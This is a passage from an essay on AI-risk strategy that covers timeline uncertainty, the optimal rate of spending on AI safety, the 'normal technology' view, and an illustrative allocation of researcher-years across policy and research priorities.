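Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting it soon, has a wide distribution. Ord reads that distribution as giving a 28% chance of AI at the level of top human experts during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that.

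Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when people would be least ready. But he suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started to bet on it. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, governments and technology may be different. Ord therefore advises against tying plans too closely to current conditions, or compromising one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

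Ord uses a book as an example of slow work. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so a new book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's figures, it would keep about half. If an author thinks a book would do three times as much good as a report that takes a few months, before accounting for AI's arrival, the book would still be worth about 2.4 times as much as the report on Ord's dates and 1.5 times on Kokotajlo's.

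Ord also notes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which favours direct work today. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for timelines. Founding a research field or training students could therefore belong in a portfolio even if many people expect AI soon.

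### How fast to spend

Funders face the same question about timing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a study published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Research and influence add to "preparedness", and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of it, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder tries to maximise

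U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where f(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule in most scenarios spent between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital a year, and they estimate that actual spending is no more than 3%. They compared their schedules with a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence. The gains over this baseline depended on the difficulty of the problem and the median date of AGI.

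| Median date of AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These gains are proportional, so if constant spending gave a 28% chance of success, a gain of 14.9% would raise it to about 32%. Elsewhere, Cook and Corlouer put the gain for medium difficulty and 2040 at about 30%, twice the figure in their table, without explaining the difference. The best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the growth in the funder's capital.

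The result depends on several guesses, including that doubling research spending speeds up research by 23%, that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and that capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. The model has around 40 such inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out research that other people pay for, which he and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness.

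The study's estimate of available money was soon out of date. Of the $32.3 billion it included across the effective altruism movement, $17 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the study came out. In the study's tests, slower capital growth lowered the best spending rate but left it above the actual rate. The advice to spend faster may therefore still hold, though the recommended percentages are unreliable.

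Their results on warnings may be more useful. If a clear sign came six months before AGI and the funder could spend 10% of its money in that time, the outcome was 36% better than with no sign. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% better. A funder could apply this by keeping a reserve for the junctures likely to give warning and planning how to spend it quickly.

### Build resilience instead of waiting for a moment

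Other strategists doubt that any moment will be decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on a paper and book project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He thinks society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track. His advice to policymakers is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as when a hospital keeps treating patients while its computers are down.

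According to oliviahelens's critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* also argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The critic thinks the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

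This position mostly lowers p for sudden junctures. If the chance that automated research causes a rapid acceleration is 4% instead of 40%, that juncture's score falls from 10 to 1. The scores for reliance on AI judgement and the declining need for labour would change much less, because neither requires a sudden jump.

So far, the slow spread of AI among firms supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The rapid rise in AI's share of research at Anthropic is harder to fit with it, although that share doesn't measure effects on the wider world. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cautions readers not to adopt the view just because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't make anyone abandon it.

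Resilience only helps if somebody is left to recover. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack, but nobody could undo a loss of control. The case for relying mainly on resilience therefore depends on such outcomes being very unlikely.

### An example portfolio

A large funder can't simply put everyone on the juncture with the highest score. Under logarithmic returns, each extra year of work raises r and lowers the score of the next one. After x extra years, the score is

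p × s × n / (r + x).

The best division therefore adds people to the top-scoring juncture until its score falls to the next one's, then splits newcomers between the two to keep their scores equal, and so on down the list. The table applies this rule to the earlier illustrative scores, with the division columns in researcher-years. Lasting labour protections and the early rules on space and digital minds have separate rows because few people work on either.

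| Kind of work | Starting score | Division of 1,000 | Division of 10,000 | 10,000, deferring to AI | 10,000, halt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command over AI | 30 | 875 | 3,390 | 190 | 0 |
| Reliance on AI judgement | 20 | 125 | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting labour protections | 15 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 10 | 0 | 4,630 | 9,810 | 0 |
| International agreement | 8 | 0 | 420 | 0 | 10,000 |
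| Early rules on space and digital minds | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small funder with 1,000 years of work to allocate would put most of them into command. A funder with 10,000 would put the largest share into automated research, because the stakes there are high enough that a lot of extra work would still be useful. A person choosing a job and a foundation choosing a strategy can therefore reach different answers from the same numbers.

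The deferral column assumes an 80% chance that AI help arrives in time for everything except alignment, so the other scores fall to a fifth. Nearly all the work then goes to automated research, which includes alignment. The halt column uses the pessimist's numbers above. It also cuts the remaining scores to a tenth because those problems would matter only if people kept control. Even after all 10,000 years of work had gone to the halt, an extra year on it would score 18, twice as much as an extra year on alignment.

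Some work helps with several junctures at once. Clear public rules for how AI models behave could make coups harder, improve the advice that officials get and support treaties. Training officials to understand AI may help with every juncture, including unforeseen ones, but would usually help less with each one than specialised work would.

General work counts towards all six junctures, so it can match specialised work while being less useful for each one. The six starting scores add up to 86, so a year of general work that was 35% as useful for each juncture would score 30, the same as a year of specialised work on command. After the funder has added 10,000 years of specialised work, five of the scores are equal at about 7, and general work needs to be only 18% as useful to match them. A large funder should therefore spend more on general work than a small one.

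The required figure is higher when strategists are confident that a single juncture matters most. It is about 26% in the deferral portfolio and 53% in the halt portfolio, where a year of general work is weighed against a year spent on the one juncture that seems to matter.

A real portfolio would change more slowly than the table suggests. The 3,390 person-years for command would take about 340 people ten years, and the field has only a few dozen, so a funder would have to pay for training first. Funders can also learn as they go, so they have reason to keep a few people on junctures that the rule leaves out. For example, if AI agents began to solve alignment problems that have no ready-made tests, and people could confirm the solutions, a funder could move some people towards the deferral column.
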